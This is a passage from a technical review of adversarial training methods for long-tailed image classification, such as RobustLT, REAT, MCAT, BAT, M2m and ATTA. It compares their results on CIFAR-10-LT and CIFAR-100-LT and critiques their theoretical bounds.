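Tail robustness rises in all twelve comparisons, by 1.3 to 8.4 points. The spread over three randomly drawn versions of each dataset is mostly below half a point and always below one point, so chance does not explain the result. The gains are largest for methods that already use balanced softmax or a variant of it, the opposite of what one would expect from the two-class model.

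On CIFAR-100-LT, Zhang and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.5$ and tested ratios of 5 and 50 in the same way. All six methods improved at both ratios, but tail robustness rose by only 0.7 to 2.0 points.

The common classes lose some robustness in exchange. With balanced softmax and augmentation at ratio 50, tail robustness rose from 28.60% to 35.98%, while robustness on the two largest classes fell from about 76% to 67%, judging from the overall scores. Overall robustness still increased, from 37.98% to 42.11%, because the tail contains four times as many classes.

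The improvement also holds under AutoAttack, so it does not come merely from making PGD fail. At ratio 50, overall AutoAttack accuracy rose from 34.57% to 37.49% for balanced softmax with augmentation and from 26.15% to 27.49% for plain training. REAT gained 2.87 points, RoBal 2.11, TAET 1.76 and AWP only 0.09. Balanced softmax with augmentation gained less under AutoAttack (2.9 points) than under PGD (4.1 points).

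### The cost in clean accuracy

Larger perturbations usually reduce accuracy on unaltered images, but in the table this clean accuracy rises in ten of the twelve comparisons. One reason is that a model with a strong bias towards airplanes misclassifies many ordinary trucks, so moving the boundary also corrects errors on unaltered images. With plain training at ratio 100, clean accuracy on the tail rose from 40.45% to 42.08%.

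The other reason is that the budgets are phased in. On CIFAR-10-LT, they reach full size only after 80% of training (or at the end, for TAET), and the model trains on weaker attacks until then. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that class-wise budgets alone may not improve clean and robust accuracy together, and say that phasing them in makes this possible. The table therefore probably understates the drawbacks of class-wise budgets.

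A loss of clean accuracy becomes visible when the base method has already corrected most of the bias. At ratio 100, balanced softmax with augmentation lost 1.5 points of clean accuracy overall and 1.7 points on the tail (from 70.62% to 68.93%). If the runs were independent, the overall loss is about three standard errors and the tail loss just over two. The tail classes became 5.9 points more robust but probably somewhat less accurate on clean images. RoBal, the method with the next-highest clean accuracy at that ratio, lost 0.7 points overall and nothing measurable on the tail. At ratio 50, however, balanced softmax with augmentation gained half a point of clean accuracy overall and 1.4 points on the tail.

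### How far the gains depend on the settings

As Zhang and colleagues increased $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.6, robust accuracy rose and then fell. They attribute the fall to budgets above $\mu_1$, where the attack can reverse even the robust features. This explanation is hard to check because $\mu_1$ can't be measured directly from a photograph. A simpler explanation is that the budgets become extreme. At $\alpha = 0.6$ and ratio 50, the training budget would be 17.8/255 for trucks, more than twice the test budget, and 3.2/255 for airplanes, well under half of it.

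The choice of network matters even more. These results are for balanced softmax with augmentation on CIFAR-10-LT at ratio 50:

| Network | Tail robust | Gain | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 31.50% → 32.49% | +0.99 | 72.86% → 73.39% |
| ResNet-50 | 33.01% → 34.07% | +1.06 | 72.86% → 74.29% |
| DeiT-S, a vision transformer | 27.95% → 28.66% | +0.71 | 58.30% → 60.83% |
| WRN-28-10 | 28.60% → 35.98% | +7.38 | 77.09% → 77.61% |

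ResNet-50 is much larger than ResNet-18 but gained hardly more from RobustLT, which counts against Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that the method suits large models better. The outlier is WRN-28-10, the network in their main experiments. Its tail robustness before RobustLT was lower than that of either ResNet, so some of its 7.4-point gain may be recovery from an unusually weak start. The wide network may, for example, overfit more during adversarial training. The data augmentation also differed between ResNet-18 and WRN-28-10. A gain of about one point is the safer expectation for other networks.

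### Comparisons on long-tailed data

Zhang and colleagues also added CFA and DAFA to balanced softmax with augmentation, using WRN-28-10 at ratio 50. CFA reached 30.27% tail robustness and DAFA 30.30%, compared with 28.60% for the base method and 35.98% for RobustLT. CFA and DAFA performed almost equally even though CFA gives larger budgets to strong classes and DAFA gives them to weak classes, which suggests that the other parts of these methods matter at least as much as their budgets.

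Zhao and colleagues reran all three methods while testing their own confusion-geometry method. They used three networks and three base methods (plain PGD training, TRADES and AWP) on CIFAR-10-LT at ratio 50. The averages below, calculated from their nine results for each method, are changes in percentage points from the base method.

| Method | Classes with larger budgets | Tail robust | Overall robust | Overall clean |
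|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFA | already robust | +1.4 | +1.6 | +0.7 |
| DAFA | hard, at the expense of similar ones | +6.1 | +2.5 | +7.3 |
| RobustLT | rare | +5.0 | +3.4 | +3.0 |

DAFA and RobustLT, which give weak or rare classes larger perturbation budgets, did far better on tail classes than CFA, which lowered tail robustness with TRADES on all three networks. DAFA beat RobustLT on tail classes in five of the nine settings and had much higher clean accuracy on average. DAFA doesn't use class counts, but it can still respond to the imbalance in long-tailed data because the model gives rare classes low probabilities and often misclassifies them as common ones.

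These averages do not isolate the effect of the budgets. DAFA's loss weights produced most of its improvement on balanced data, and they could easily do so here too. RobustLT's results also vary widely around their average. With AWP on WideResNet, it raised clean accuracy from 53.39% to 68.91%. With AWP on PreActResNet, it lowered all four scores, including clean accuracy, which fell from 50.78% to 45.82%. Zhao and colleagues report no error bars, so some of this variation may come from unstable runs.

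Their AutoAttack results need particular caution. For plain PGD training on WideResNet, they report 28.90% accuracy under AutoAttack and 26.86% under PGD. AutoAttack is the stricter attack and should give the lower accuracy, so the two figures may come from different models. RobustLT improves on this baseline by 4.7 points under PGD but only 1.1 under AutoAttack. It raises tail accuracy under AutoAttack from 15.48% to 17.75%, but DAFA reaches 18.64%.

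Zhao and colleagues did not add RobustLT to balanced softmax, so their results provide little evidence about the setting in which Zhang and colleagues found some of the largest improvements. The rerun supports Zhang and colleagues' findings for plain adversarial training, where RobustLT raised tail robustness under PGD by 5.4 to 6.0 points on all three networks, while clean accuracy stayed level or rose by up to 1.9 points.

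## How else can an attack be made to serve rare classes?

RobustLT sets the attack on each image based only on the size of its class. Other methods check how far the adversarial examples differ from the originals, whether they still resemble their class, or which class the model mistakes them for. Some of these methods use a stronger attack for poorly defended classes, while others use a gentler one.

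### Strengthening weak attacks on the tail

Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Robust long-tailed recognition with distribution-aware adversarial example generation*, compared adversarial examples with the unaltered images, class by class. They found smaller differences in tail classes than in head classes and concluded that the attack generates poorer examples for the tail. A comparison of this kind has the general form

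$$D_c = \frac{1}{N_c} \sum_{x \in c} \left\| h(x+\delta) - h(x) \right\|$$

where $N_c$ is the number of images in class $c$ and $h$ stands for whatever is compared, such as the pixels, the features or the predicted probabilities. Pixels would probably show little, because ten signed steps push most of them to or near the edge of the same 8/255 budget in every class.

Distribution-Aware Adversarial Example Generation (DAG) has two parts. A "Virtual Example Creator" makes additional examples that bring more perturbations into training, and a "Gradient-Guided Calibrator" shifts this process towards the tail classes according to the measured quality of each class's examples. DAG therefore responds to how well the attack is working, whereas RobustLT's budgets would be the same for any model.

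A small difference doesn't necessarily mean the attack was weak. Suppose an attack lowers the probability the model gives the true class from 0.90 to 0.30 for an airplane image, and from 0.05 to 0.02 for a truck image. The probability falls by 0.60 for the airplane and only 0.03 for the truck, but the loss is 1.2 on the perturbed airplane and 3.9 on the perturbed truck. The truck's probability changed little because the model already had the truck wrong, and a stronger attack would only make an already difficult example more difficult.

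Another explanation favours DAG. A model trained on the same 100 truck images in every epoch may have memorised them, so a perturbation within the budget hardly affects its response. A stronger attack could then make these few images more useful. Measuring $D_c$ separately for images that the model classifies correctly and incorrectly before the attack would help distinguish the two cases.

On CIFAR-100-LT, DAG scored 4.0 points higher than RoBal under PGD. That is a large gap for this dataset, where REAT gained less than half a point over balanced softmax. But PGD is not well suited to comparisons with RoBal, because RoBal's small gradients are known to distort its score. The gain in overall robust accuracy also doesn't show how much the tail classes improved or how clean accuracy changed.

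### Keeping adversarial examples near their class

Xian, Yang and Yu (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment*, see nearly the opposite problem. They argue that when a class has few images, the attack tends to push its examples into parts of feature space where no real images lie, and that training on such examples produces unstable boundaries. Their method, MCAT, subtracts a penalty from the attack loss:

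$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \Big[ \ell(x+\delta, y) - \lambda\, d_y\big(f(x+\delta)\big) \Big], \qquad d_y(u) = \min_v \left\| u - G_y(v) \right\|_2^2$$

Here $f$ gives the features, and $G_y$ is a small network, one per class, that turns a random vector $v$ into a feature vector typical of class $y$. The penalty is the squared distance from the example's features to the nearest point that $G_y$ can produce. The algorithm trains these generators before adversarial training and then freezes them. In each attack step, it searches for the nearest point by gradient descent on $v$, starting from the last $v$ it found for that image. Unlike RBL's class weight, this penalty can change the attack's direction, because it is a second term with its own gradient.

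According to their equations, Xian and colleagues train each class's generator to minimise the average of $\|G_y(v) - f(x)\|^2$ over images and random vectors drawn independently of each other. The best solution ignores $v$ and always returns the mean feature vector of the class, so the "manifold" would be a single point. Searching over $v$ would then change nothing, yet in their experiments five search steps raised tail accuracy under AutoAttack from 18.7% to 25.6%. Either the generators never reach that solution or the program trains them differently. The generators for the rarest classes also have little data to learn from. At an imbalance ratio of 100, the smallest class in CIFAR-100-LT has five images to train a generator with about 1.7 million weights.

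A second problem is that the training loss, as printed, would reward the model for moving perturbed features away from their class. The objective minimises the whole bracket over the model's parameters, and minimising $-\lambda d_y$ means increasing the distance. The penalty makes sense in the attack loss, but the training loss should leave it out or add it with a plus sign.

The theoretical guarantee has the same confusion of signs. Xian and colleagues claim that ordinary robust risk exceeds the MCAT objective by at most a term that shrinks as $1/\lambda$, but their proof adds the penalty instead of subtracting it. With the minus sign restored, let $x^*$ be the worst example that an unrestricted attack finds. Then

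$$\ell(x^*, y) \le \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big[\ell - \lambda d_y\big] + \lambda\, d_y\big(f(x^*)\big)$$

so the permitted gap grows with $\lambda$. This matches common sense: the more tightly the penalty confines the training attack, the less the training prepares the model for an attacker who ignores it. AutoAttack does ignore it. MCAT can still help if implausible examples waste the model's capacity, but that is an empirical question.

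### Which part of MCAT does the work?

MCAT also adds a term to the training loss that has nothing to do with the attack. It pushes the classifier's weight vectors $W_i$ towards equal lengths and equal angles, with the classes as far apart as possible:

$$\sum_{i,j} \left( W_i^T W_j - a\,\mathbb{1}[i=j] - b \right)^2$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants. It contains no $\delta$, so it cannot change a perturbation except by changing the model. Its purpose is plausible, since Wu and colleagues found shorter weight vectors for rare classes. The paper's theorem that wide angles guarantee a robust margin is wrong as stated, though. It would rule out any image near a decision boundary, and an image can lie near a boundary however wide the angles are.

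The ablation uses CIFAR-100-LT at ratio 100. The middle columns average the accuracy of all classes with equal weight.

| Training | Clean, overall | Clean, average over classes | AutoAttack, average over classes | AutoAttack, tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base method | 56.10% | 40.60% | 17.30% | 12.10% |
| with distance penalty | 56.30% | 42.10% | 19.40% | 15.80% |
| with class separation | 56.50% | 45.30% | 21.80% | 14.90% |
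| Full MCAT | 62.30% | 51.80% | 27.40% | 20.00% |

The distance penalty improves tail robustness slightly more than class separation does (3.7 points against 2.8), but class separation improves robustness averaged over classes about twice as much as the distance penalty. Used separately, the two parts raise overall clean accuracy by only 0.2 and 0.4 points, but together they raise it by 6.2.

One possible reason is that the rows differ in more ways than they seem to. Xian and colleagues say the full version combines the distance penalty, class separation and the modified PGD attack, while the second row adds only the "manifold constraint". If that row kept the ordinary attack and put the penalty in the training loss, no row isolates the effect of modifying the attack.

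There are stronger reasons for caution about these scores. The paper reports full MCAT's overall AutoAttack accuracy in this same setting as 34.60% in the main results, 31.50% in a comparison of imbalance ratios, and up to 37.6% in the test of search steps. That six-point spread is twice MCAT's lead over its closest competitor in the main results. Overall accuracy also differs from the average over classes. The two would be equal on a balanced test set, so the overall scores seem to come from a long-tailed one. That would explain how plain adversarial training reaches 83.20% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10-LT at ratio 100, where Zhang and colleagues measured 51.01%, but not why the class averages are also high. REAT averages 21.90% under AutoAttack here, although its own paper reports 12.32% on the same dataset and network at the milder ratio of 50. Until someone reproduces the results, they are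 weak evidence that confining the attack helps rare classes.

### Balancing source and target classes

Evening out the classes that examples are pushed into predates REAT. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training*, studied it on balanced datasets, where some classes are still much less robust than others. They describe two kinds of unfairness: images of some source classes take fewer attack steps to misclassify, and misclassified images end up in some target classes more often than in others.

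Their method, Balance Adversarial Training (BAT), stops the PGD attack on each image as soon as the model misclassifies it. It keeps the last version that the model classified correctly, $x_{\text{last}}$, and the first version that it got wrong, $x_{\text{first}}$. Both lie close to the decision boundary. The training loss is

$$\ell(x_{\text{last}}, y) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x) \,\|\, p(x_{\text{first}})\big) + \alpha \Big[ \mathrm{KL}\big(u \,\|\, p(x_{\text{last}})\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(u \,\|\, p(x_{\text{first}})\big) \Big]$$

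where $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities, $u$ gives every class the same probability, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ.

The last bracket is part of the training loss, and it flattens the model's predictions. For example, with ten classes and $\alpha = 1$, the part of the loss that depends on $x_{\text{last}}$ is smallest when the true class has a probability of 55% and each of the others has 5%. Later attacks then spread more evenly across the wrong classes because those classes have similar probabilities. Sun and colleagues describe the bracket as making the attack treat target classes evenly, although the attack itself has no chosen target. Flattened predictions can also make PGD a less reliable test, as Wu and colleagues showed for small logits.

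The table gives results for ResNet-18 on balanced CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD, converted from error rates. TRADES is shown at its more robust setting.

| Method | Clean, average | Clean, worst class | Robust, average | Robust, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 86.57% | 68.60% | 47.10% | 18.80% |
| TRADES | 84.21% | 63.70% | 52.61% | 26.20% |
| BAT | 87.09% | 74.10% | 55.52% | 29.70% |
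| BAT without the flattening terms | 84.99% | 71.20% | 52.10% | 26.10% |
| BAT with the first two terms on $x$ and a full ten-step attack | 83.35% | 59.20% | 51.24% | 22.30% |

Neither part of BAT alone beats TRADES on worst-class robustness, but the two combined gain 3.5 points and also have the best clean accuracy. The table has no error bars.

This probably would not carry over to long-tailed data. BAT adds a little random noise to an image before attacking it. If the model misclassifies the noisy image, the attack stops at once and both saved versions are the original image. A truck that the model already mistakes for an airplane would therefore get no adversarial training, whereas RobustLT would attack it with the largest budget. The target classes also differ. Sun and colleagues found that adversarial examples were most often misclassified into the less robust classes, but on long-tailed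 data they are mostly misclassified into the head classes, which are the most robust.

### Turning head images into tail images

Direct control over the target class appears in an even earlier method, which serves a different purpose. Kim, Jeong and Shin (2020), in *M2m*, use perturbations to make extra training examples for rare classes. Their method, major-to-minor translation, starts from an image $x_0$ of a common class $k_0$ and looks for

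$$x^* = \arg\min_{x = x_0 + \delta} \; \ell_g(x, k) + \lambda\, z_{k_0}(x)$$

where $k$ is a rarer class, $\ell_g$ is the cross-entropy of a second classifier $g$ that was trained beforehand on the same imbalanced data, and $z_{k_0}$ is the logit that the model in training gives the original class. Ten gradient steps make $g$ confident that an airplane is a truck, while the second term reduces what the new model still recognises as an airplane. The algorithm then labels the result "truck". To a person, it usually still looks like an airplane.

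The method discards a translation with probability $\beta^{N_{k_0}-N_k}$ and uses a real image of the rare class instead. With $\beta = 0.999$ and an imbalance ratio of 100, it would keep about 99% of translations from airplane to truck but only 3% of those from ship to truck, so nearly all the new truck images come from much larger classes. The method is designed to favor large classes because they offer more varied images and $g$ can better identify which of their features to erase.

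On CIFAR-10-LT at ratio 100, a ResNet-32 reached 78.3% clean accuracy with M2m, compared with 68.7% for ordinary training and 75.2% for showing rare images more often late in training. The perturbation is essential. When Kim and colleagues put rare-class labels on unperturbed images, accuracy on the two largest classes fell from 93.3% to 78.4%. When they gave the perturbed images random labels instead of the intended ones, accuracy on the eight rarest classes was 3.3 points lower. The perturbations evidently carry some information about the rare class that generalizes to new images.

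M2m does not make a truck harder to attack, and Kim and colleagues did not test robustness. Adversarial training moves a truck image away from "truck" and keeps its label, so the model learns to ignore the perturbation. M2m instead moves an airplane image towards "truck" and changes its label to match, which teaches the model to rely on the perturbation. If the change fits within 8/255, a robust model should still classify the image as an airplane, but M2m trains the model to classify it as a truck. Adding M2m's examples to adversarial training unchanged could therefore teach the model the sensitivity that attackers exploit. Using an adversarially trained $g$ might reduce the conflict, since fooling it would generally take larger and more visible changes.

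### Strength, plausibility or target class

The methods even out different things, and they would treat a poorly recognised truck in different ways.

| Method | What it evens out | Treatment of the truck | Robustness result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAG | attack strength | more perturbation | 4.0 points above RoBal overall, long-tailed |
| MCAT | plausibility of examples | stays near the features of other trucks | tail up 7.9 points, together with class separation |
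| BAT | closeness to the boundary; predicted wrong classes | attack stops at the first error | worst class up 10.9 points over plain training, balanced data |
| M2m | number of examples per class, by choosing the target | altered airplanes join it as "trucks" | not tested |

DAG and MCAT conflict most directly. If DAG measures its difference in features, it treats a small difference for a truck as a fault to correct, while MCAT may penalise a large one. Each method could suit different images. A truck that the model has memorised may need a stronger attack, while one that it already misclassifies may gain nothing from it. A rule that depends only on class size cannot distinguish these cases.

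Balancing the target classes has the weakest rationale, because adversarial training keeps each example's original label. An airplane pushed into "truck" is still labeled "airplane", so training on it makes the model less likely to predict "truck". More such examples would make the predicted labels look more balanced while moving the decision boundary further into the truck class. Steering trucks towards "ship" instead of "airplane" also gives the model less practice against the error that a real attack is most likely to cause.

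## Should adversarial examples overlap less from one epoch to the next?

In the REAT paper, Li and colleagues argue that a model learns little from an image's adversarial example if it repeats the one from the previous epoch, so successive examples should overlap less. In the RobustLT paper, Zhang and colleagues argue instead that large shifts between successive sets of adversarial examples harm robustness, so the sets should change slowly.

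### The case for less overlap

Li and colleagues treat each adversarial example as a sample from a small neighbourhood around the original image, so sampling the same point twice adds nothing. They expect RBL's weights to make the attack produce examples the model has not yet trained on, especially in tail classes.

As evidence, they measured the Euclidean distance between adversarial examples made from the same image in consecutive epochs, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10-LT at an imbalance ratio of 50. In tail classes, the distances were larger with RBL than without it, which they show in a chart without giving numbers. They conclude that RBL produces more informative examples.

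A distance of this kind mostly counts changed signs. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), and PGD leaves most of them at or near the edge of the budget. If a share $s$ of the perturbation's signs changes between epochs, the distance is about

$$\frac{16}{255}\sqrt{3072\, s}$$

This gives 1.1 when 10% of the signs change and 2.5 when half of them do, which is what two unrelated perturbations would give.

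A large distance can mean that the attack has found a new weakness, but it can also be noise. If the model has memorised a truck image, the gradient on that image is close to zero, and tiny changes in the model can flip the gradient's signs. The distance also grows when the decision boundary moves more between epochs, which is likely in a class with only 100 images. Neither effect makes the examples more useful for training.

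RBL probably did not cause the larger distances either. Its class weights cancel in a signed PGD step, and the loss has no term that compares the new perturbation with the old one. An attack loss that rewards less overlap would need such a term, for example $\ell(x+\delta, y) + \lambda \|\delta - \delta_{\text{prev}}\|^2$. The two sets of distances may differ because they come from two separately trained models. The larger distances also have no clear link to robustness, since the gain from RBL alone was within the noise.

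*Batch-in-Batch* (2024) raises a similar concern about balanced training. Most methods choose the attack's starting points independently in each epoch, so nothing prevents the model from training on similar examples in consecutive epochs. The paper's framework changes the starting points and also selects which examples to train on, so any gain could come from either change.

### Adversarial examples that still work an epoch later

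Li and colleagues also assume that the distribution of predicted labels changes little from one epoch to the next. Otherwise, the counts behind RBL's weights would be out of date. They write that earlier work has "proven" this, citing *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2019). That paper reports an experiment, not a proof, and the experiment didn't measure changes in the distribution of predicted labels.

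Zheng and colleagues trained one model on CIFAR-10 and another on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. For each, they attacked copies saved in the three preceding epochs and tested whether the resulting examples also worked against the later model. The ratios of error rates and losses between the later model and the earlier copies were all above 0.93, higher than for models trained separately from different random seeds.

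These ratios don't depend on which wrong class the model chooses, so an airplane that the earlier model mistakes for a bird and the later one for a ship counts as a successful transfer. Both datasets were also balanced. Zheng and colleagues found that the model's parameters change drastically early in training, which makes early perturbations useless later. The assumption behind RBL is therefore plausible late in training, but their experiment does not establish it for long-tailed data.

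Zheng and colleagues used the carry-over between epochs to increase overlap. Their method, ATTA, starts each attack from the perturbation the previous epoch produced for the same image. It reverses the random crops and flips of data augmentation so that the stored perturbation still lines up with the image. On CIFAR-10, it starts over every ten epochs. The table gives results for a WideResNet-34-10 on balanced CIFAR-10.

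| Attack during training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ten steps, new start each epoch | 87.49% | 47.07% |
| Ten steps, continued from the last epoch | 83.80% | 54.33% |
| One step, continued | 85.71% | 50.96% |
| One step, continued, but not realigned after crops and flips | 91.65% | 42.55% |
| One step, continued, without crops or flips | 82.53% | 41.64% |

With ten steps, starting each attack from the previous epoch's perturbations raised robust accuracy by 7.3 points and lowered clean accuracy by 3.7. Reusing perturbations evidently doesn't have to reduce robustness, but the overlap probably didn't cause the gain. A continued attack is stronger because its steps accumulate across epochs. On CIFAR-10, one step per epoch over ten epochs raised the loss as much as twelve steps from a new start. The ordinary ten-step run also took about three times as long as the continued one,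 so it probably trained for more epochs and may have overfitted more.

The last row is the most relevant to rare classes. Without crops and flips, the model trains on the same images in every epoch, and robust accuracy is 9.3 points lower. Reusing perturbations on varied crops did no clear harm in this experiment, so a class with 100 photographs may need more varied images rather than more varied perturbations.

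### The case for smaller shifts

The argument for RobustLT starts from a bound on the final model's robust risk. Let $h_t$ be the model after update $t$, and $P_t$ the distribution of adversarial examples made against it. Theorem 3.1 of Zhang and colleagues can be written as

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(h_T) \le \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\, a_t + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} R_t\, s_t, \qquad s_t = c_1 \left\{ \sqrt{\rho^2+1}\; W_{c_2+q}(P_t, P_{t-1}) \right\}^{\frac{c_2+q}{q}}$$

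Here $a_t$ is the average loss of $h_t$ on the examples made against the previous model, $h_{t-1}$. The weights $r_t$ can be any non-negative numbers that add up to $T$, and $R_t = r_1 + \dots + r_t$. The constants $c_1$, $c_2$ and $\rho$ limit how fast the loss and the model's output can change, and $q$ can be any number with $q \ge 1$. In words, the final robust risk is at most a weighted average of the losses during training plus a weighted sum of the shifts between successive adversarial distributions.

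$W$ is a Wasserstein distance, which *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (2019) explains as the minimum cost of moving probability mass to change one distribution into another. Suppose a distribution consists of two points, at 0 and 1. If both move up by 0.2, the Wasserstein distance is 0.2. If they instead swap places, each point moves by 1, but the distance is zero because the distribution is unchanged.

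An upper bound only limits how high the risk can be. A change in training could lower the bound from 0.9 to 0.8 while the actual risk rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The theorem therefore allows a high final risk when the shifts are large, but it doesn't show that large shifts cause one.

It also gives early shifts the least weight. With $r_t = 1$ for every update, $R_t = t$, so in a run of 100 updates the first shift has a weight of 0.01 and the last a weight of 1. The weights are free, so we can also put everything on the last update, with $r_T = T$ and all the others zero. The bound then becomes

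$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(h_T) \le a_T + s_T$$

and every shift before the last one drops out. Under the theorem's own assumptions, this is the tightest version. Zhang and colleagues assume that each update does not raise the loss on the current adversarial examples, which gives $a_{t+1} \le \mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(h_t) \le a_t + s_t$. Moving weight to a later update can therefore never raise the bound. The theorem gives no reason to control shifts early in training, which is where RobustLT controls them.

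The exponent in $s_t$ is also wrong. The proof raises a term with exponent $c_2$ to the power $q$, which should give $c_2 q$, but it gives $c_2 + q$. If $c_1 = c_2 = \rho = q = 1$ and every input shifts by 0.1, the loss can change by 0.1, but the printed formula allows only $(\sqrt{2} \times 0.1)^2 = 0.02$. Correcting the exponent leaves the bound's general form and weights unchanged.

### Phasing in the budgets

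RobustLT limits the shifts by limiting the perturbations. Two adversarial examples made from the same image can't be far apart if both are close to the original. Zhang and colleagues expect the largest shifts early on, when the model is changing fastest, so they raise each class's budget gradually from zero:

$$\epsilon_y^{(t)} = \min\left\{ \frac{t-1}{\beta T},\, 1 \right\} \epsilon_y$$

where $\epsilon_y$ is the full budget of class $y$ and $\beta$ is the fraction of training over which the budget rises. In their pseudocode, the budgets change once per epoch.

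With $\beta = 0.8$ and 100 epochs, the budgets reach half their full size in epoch 41. At an imbalance ratio of 50, this is 6.5/255 for trucks and 2.8/255 for airplanes. The budgets average 60% of their full size over the whole run, or about 7.7/255 for trucks. RobustLT thus ends with a much stronger attack on trucks than standard training uses, but its average attack on them is slightly weaker.

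Zhang and colleagues varied $\beta$ while training with balanced softmax and data augmentation. On the wide network, raising $\beta$ from 0 to 0.8 improved both robust and clean accuracy. When $\beta$ was too large, clean accuracy stayed high but robustness fell, because the model trained too much on weak attacks. They plotted these results without giving exact values. The best setting also depends on the data. They used 0.6 on CIFAR-100-LT and values from 0.2 to 0.8 on a long-tailed version of Tiny-ImageNet, depending on the base method.

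They note that a gradual start is also common on balanced data, where it usually takes up no more than 20% of training on CIFAR-10 and has little effect. They do not compare the effects of a long gradual start on balanced and long-tailed data, so the benefit may not be specific to class imbalance.

To show that phasing in the budgets stabilises the adversarial distributions, the paper takes adversarial examples every ten epochs and projects the model's logits for them into two dimensions. Successive sets overlap more when the budgets rise gradually. But this would happen anyway, because examples with a budget near zero are almost identical to the original images. The theorem is also about the images, whereas the logits change whenever the model does, even if the images stay the same.

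The improvement from a larger $\beta$ could have other causes. *A Closer Look at Curriculum Adversarial Training* (Shi and Liu, 2024) developed the approach that Zhang and colleagues build on, which treats the examples from each iteration as samples from a different distribution. Shi and Liu studied training in which the adversarial examples become gradually harder, and derived error bounds to explain why this helps. The benefit of a larger $\beta$ could therefore come from the order of difficulty, with small distribution shifts as a by-product.

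Reduced overfitting is another possible explanation. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, proved that models trained on hard examples generalise worse than those trained on easy ones, and that the gap grows with the budget. With $\beta = 0.8$, the model trains at full budget for only the last fifth of the run, which leaves less time for such overfitting. The same result suggests that RobustLT's large final budgets for rare classes may increase overfitting.

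### How far the claims conflict

Li and colleagues measure the distance between paired examples, while the theorem uses the distance between whole distributions. Matching each example with its own successor is one way of turning one distribution into the next, though not necessarily the cheapest. For $n$ images, with $x_i^{(t)}$ the adversarial example made from image $i$ in epoch $t$, this gives

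$$W_1(P_t, P_{t+1}) \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left\| x_i^{(t+1)} - x_i^{(t)} \right\|$$

In principle, then, the individual examples can move a lot while the distribution stays where it is. That would satisfy both claims.

On a real training set, the two measures should nearly coincide, provided they use the same kind of distance. Suppose two photographs differ by more than 32/255 per pixel value on average, as unrelated photographs usually do. With a budget of 8/255, an adversarial example of one photograph is then always closer to its own successor than to the other's. If this holds for every pair of training images, the matching with the smallest total distance pairs each example with its own successor, and the two sides of the inequality are equal.

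The claims differ more in which examples they cover. Li and colleagues want more movement in the tail classes, which hold about 6% of the training images at an imbalance ratio of 50. If all examples initially moved equally far and those in the four tail classes then moved 50% farther, the average movement across the training set would rise by only 3%. It would rise by 20% if every class counted equally, as in the version of the bound that Zhang and colleagues use for balanced test data.

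The distances in REAT also span an epoch, which has about 110 updates at ratio 50, whereas the theorem applies to one update at a time. Many small steps can add up to a large change over an epoch.

RobustLT might do well on Li and colleagues' measure. Once the budgets reach full size, two successive truck examples can differ by up to 25.8/255 at each pixel, compared with 16/255 under the standard budget. If the same share of signs changes, the distance between them is 61% larger. RobustLT would thus reduce the distance between successive examples early in training and increase it for rare classes later. The share of signs that change would be a fairer measure of overlap because it doesn't depend on the budget.

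Both claims could be partly right. Early in training, the model's weaknesses change so quickly that training against them may be wasted. Later, a model that has memorised its few truck images may need new variations. But the existing evidence does not separate the effect of overlap from that of attack strength. ATTA makes the attack stronger as it increases overlap, and phasing in the budgets makes the attack weaker.

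### Varying the overlap alone

A decisive experiment would change the overlap while keeping the budgets, the class sizes and the training loss the same. The models could train with balanced softmax on CIFAR-10-LT, with a constant budget of 8/255 for every class. For each image, the algorithm would run PGD from eight random starting points and discard any result whose loss is far from the median. One group of models would train on the remaining example closest to the previous epoch's example, another on the one farthest from it, and a third on one chosen at random. The algorithm would have to align the stored perturbations with each epoch's crops and flips, as in ATTA.

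The attacks in all three groups would then be nearly equal in strength and require the same amount of computation. Applying the rule only to tail classes, or only in the first or second half of training, would test the more specific versions of the two claims. Better tail robustness from the farthest examples would support Li and colleagues' claim, while an advantage for the closest examples, particularly early in training, would support Zhang and colleagues' claim.

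Given the variation that Yue and colleagues found between repeated runs, the experiment would need roughly 14 models per group to detect a half-point difference in overall accuracy under AutoAttack. Tail accuracy probably varies more, which would require more models. Measuring how far apart the eight candidates are would be a useful first step, because if PGD finds almost the same perturbation from every starting point, choosing among the candidates can't change the overlap much.

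RobustLT's gradual increase needs a separate test because it changes the budgets by design. One group of models would train with budgets that rise over the first 80% of epochs. Another would use the same budgets in random order over those epochs. Both would train with full budgets for the final 20%. The average strength would be equal, but the second group's adversarial examples would shift much more from epoch to epoch. If the two groups ended up equally robust, neither small shifts nor the order of difficulty could explain the benefit of the gradual increase.

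## Does changing the attack help more than changing the loss or the data?

On CIFAR-10-LT at an imbalance ratio of 50, changing the training loss usually helps more than changing the attack. Balanced softmax alone accounts for most of the gain in clean accuracy and a good part of the gain in robustness. Better training data can add a further robustness gain as large as the one from balanced softmax. Changing the attack adds less on most networks, although RobustLT improves some models that already use balanced softmax.

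### The same change in two places

Wu and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They tested four class-dependent versions of cross-entropy in the attack loss, the training loss or both. With ordinary cross-entropy in both places, clean accuracy was 62.29% and accuracy under AutoAttack was 26.78%. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Change to cross-entropy | Attack only | Training loss only | Both |
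|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced softmax | 64.09% / 27.31% | 71.33% / 27.82% | 73.00% / 28.28% |
| Smaller logits for rare classes | 63.98% / 25.96% | 72.93% / 29.45% | 72.70% / 27.21% |
| Margin, larger for rare classes | 61.27% / 28.23% | 60.70% / 26.75% | 60.79% / 26.97% |
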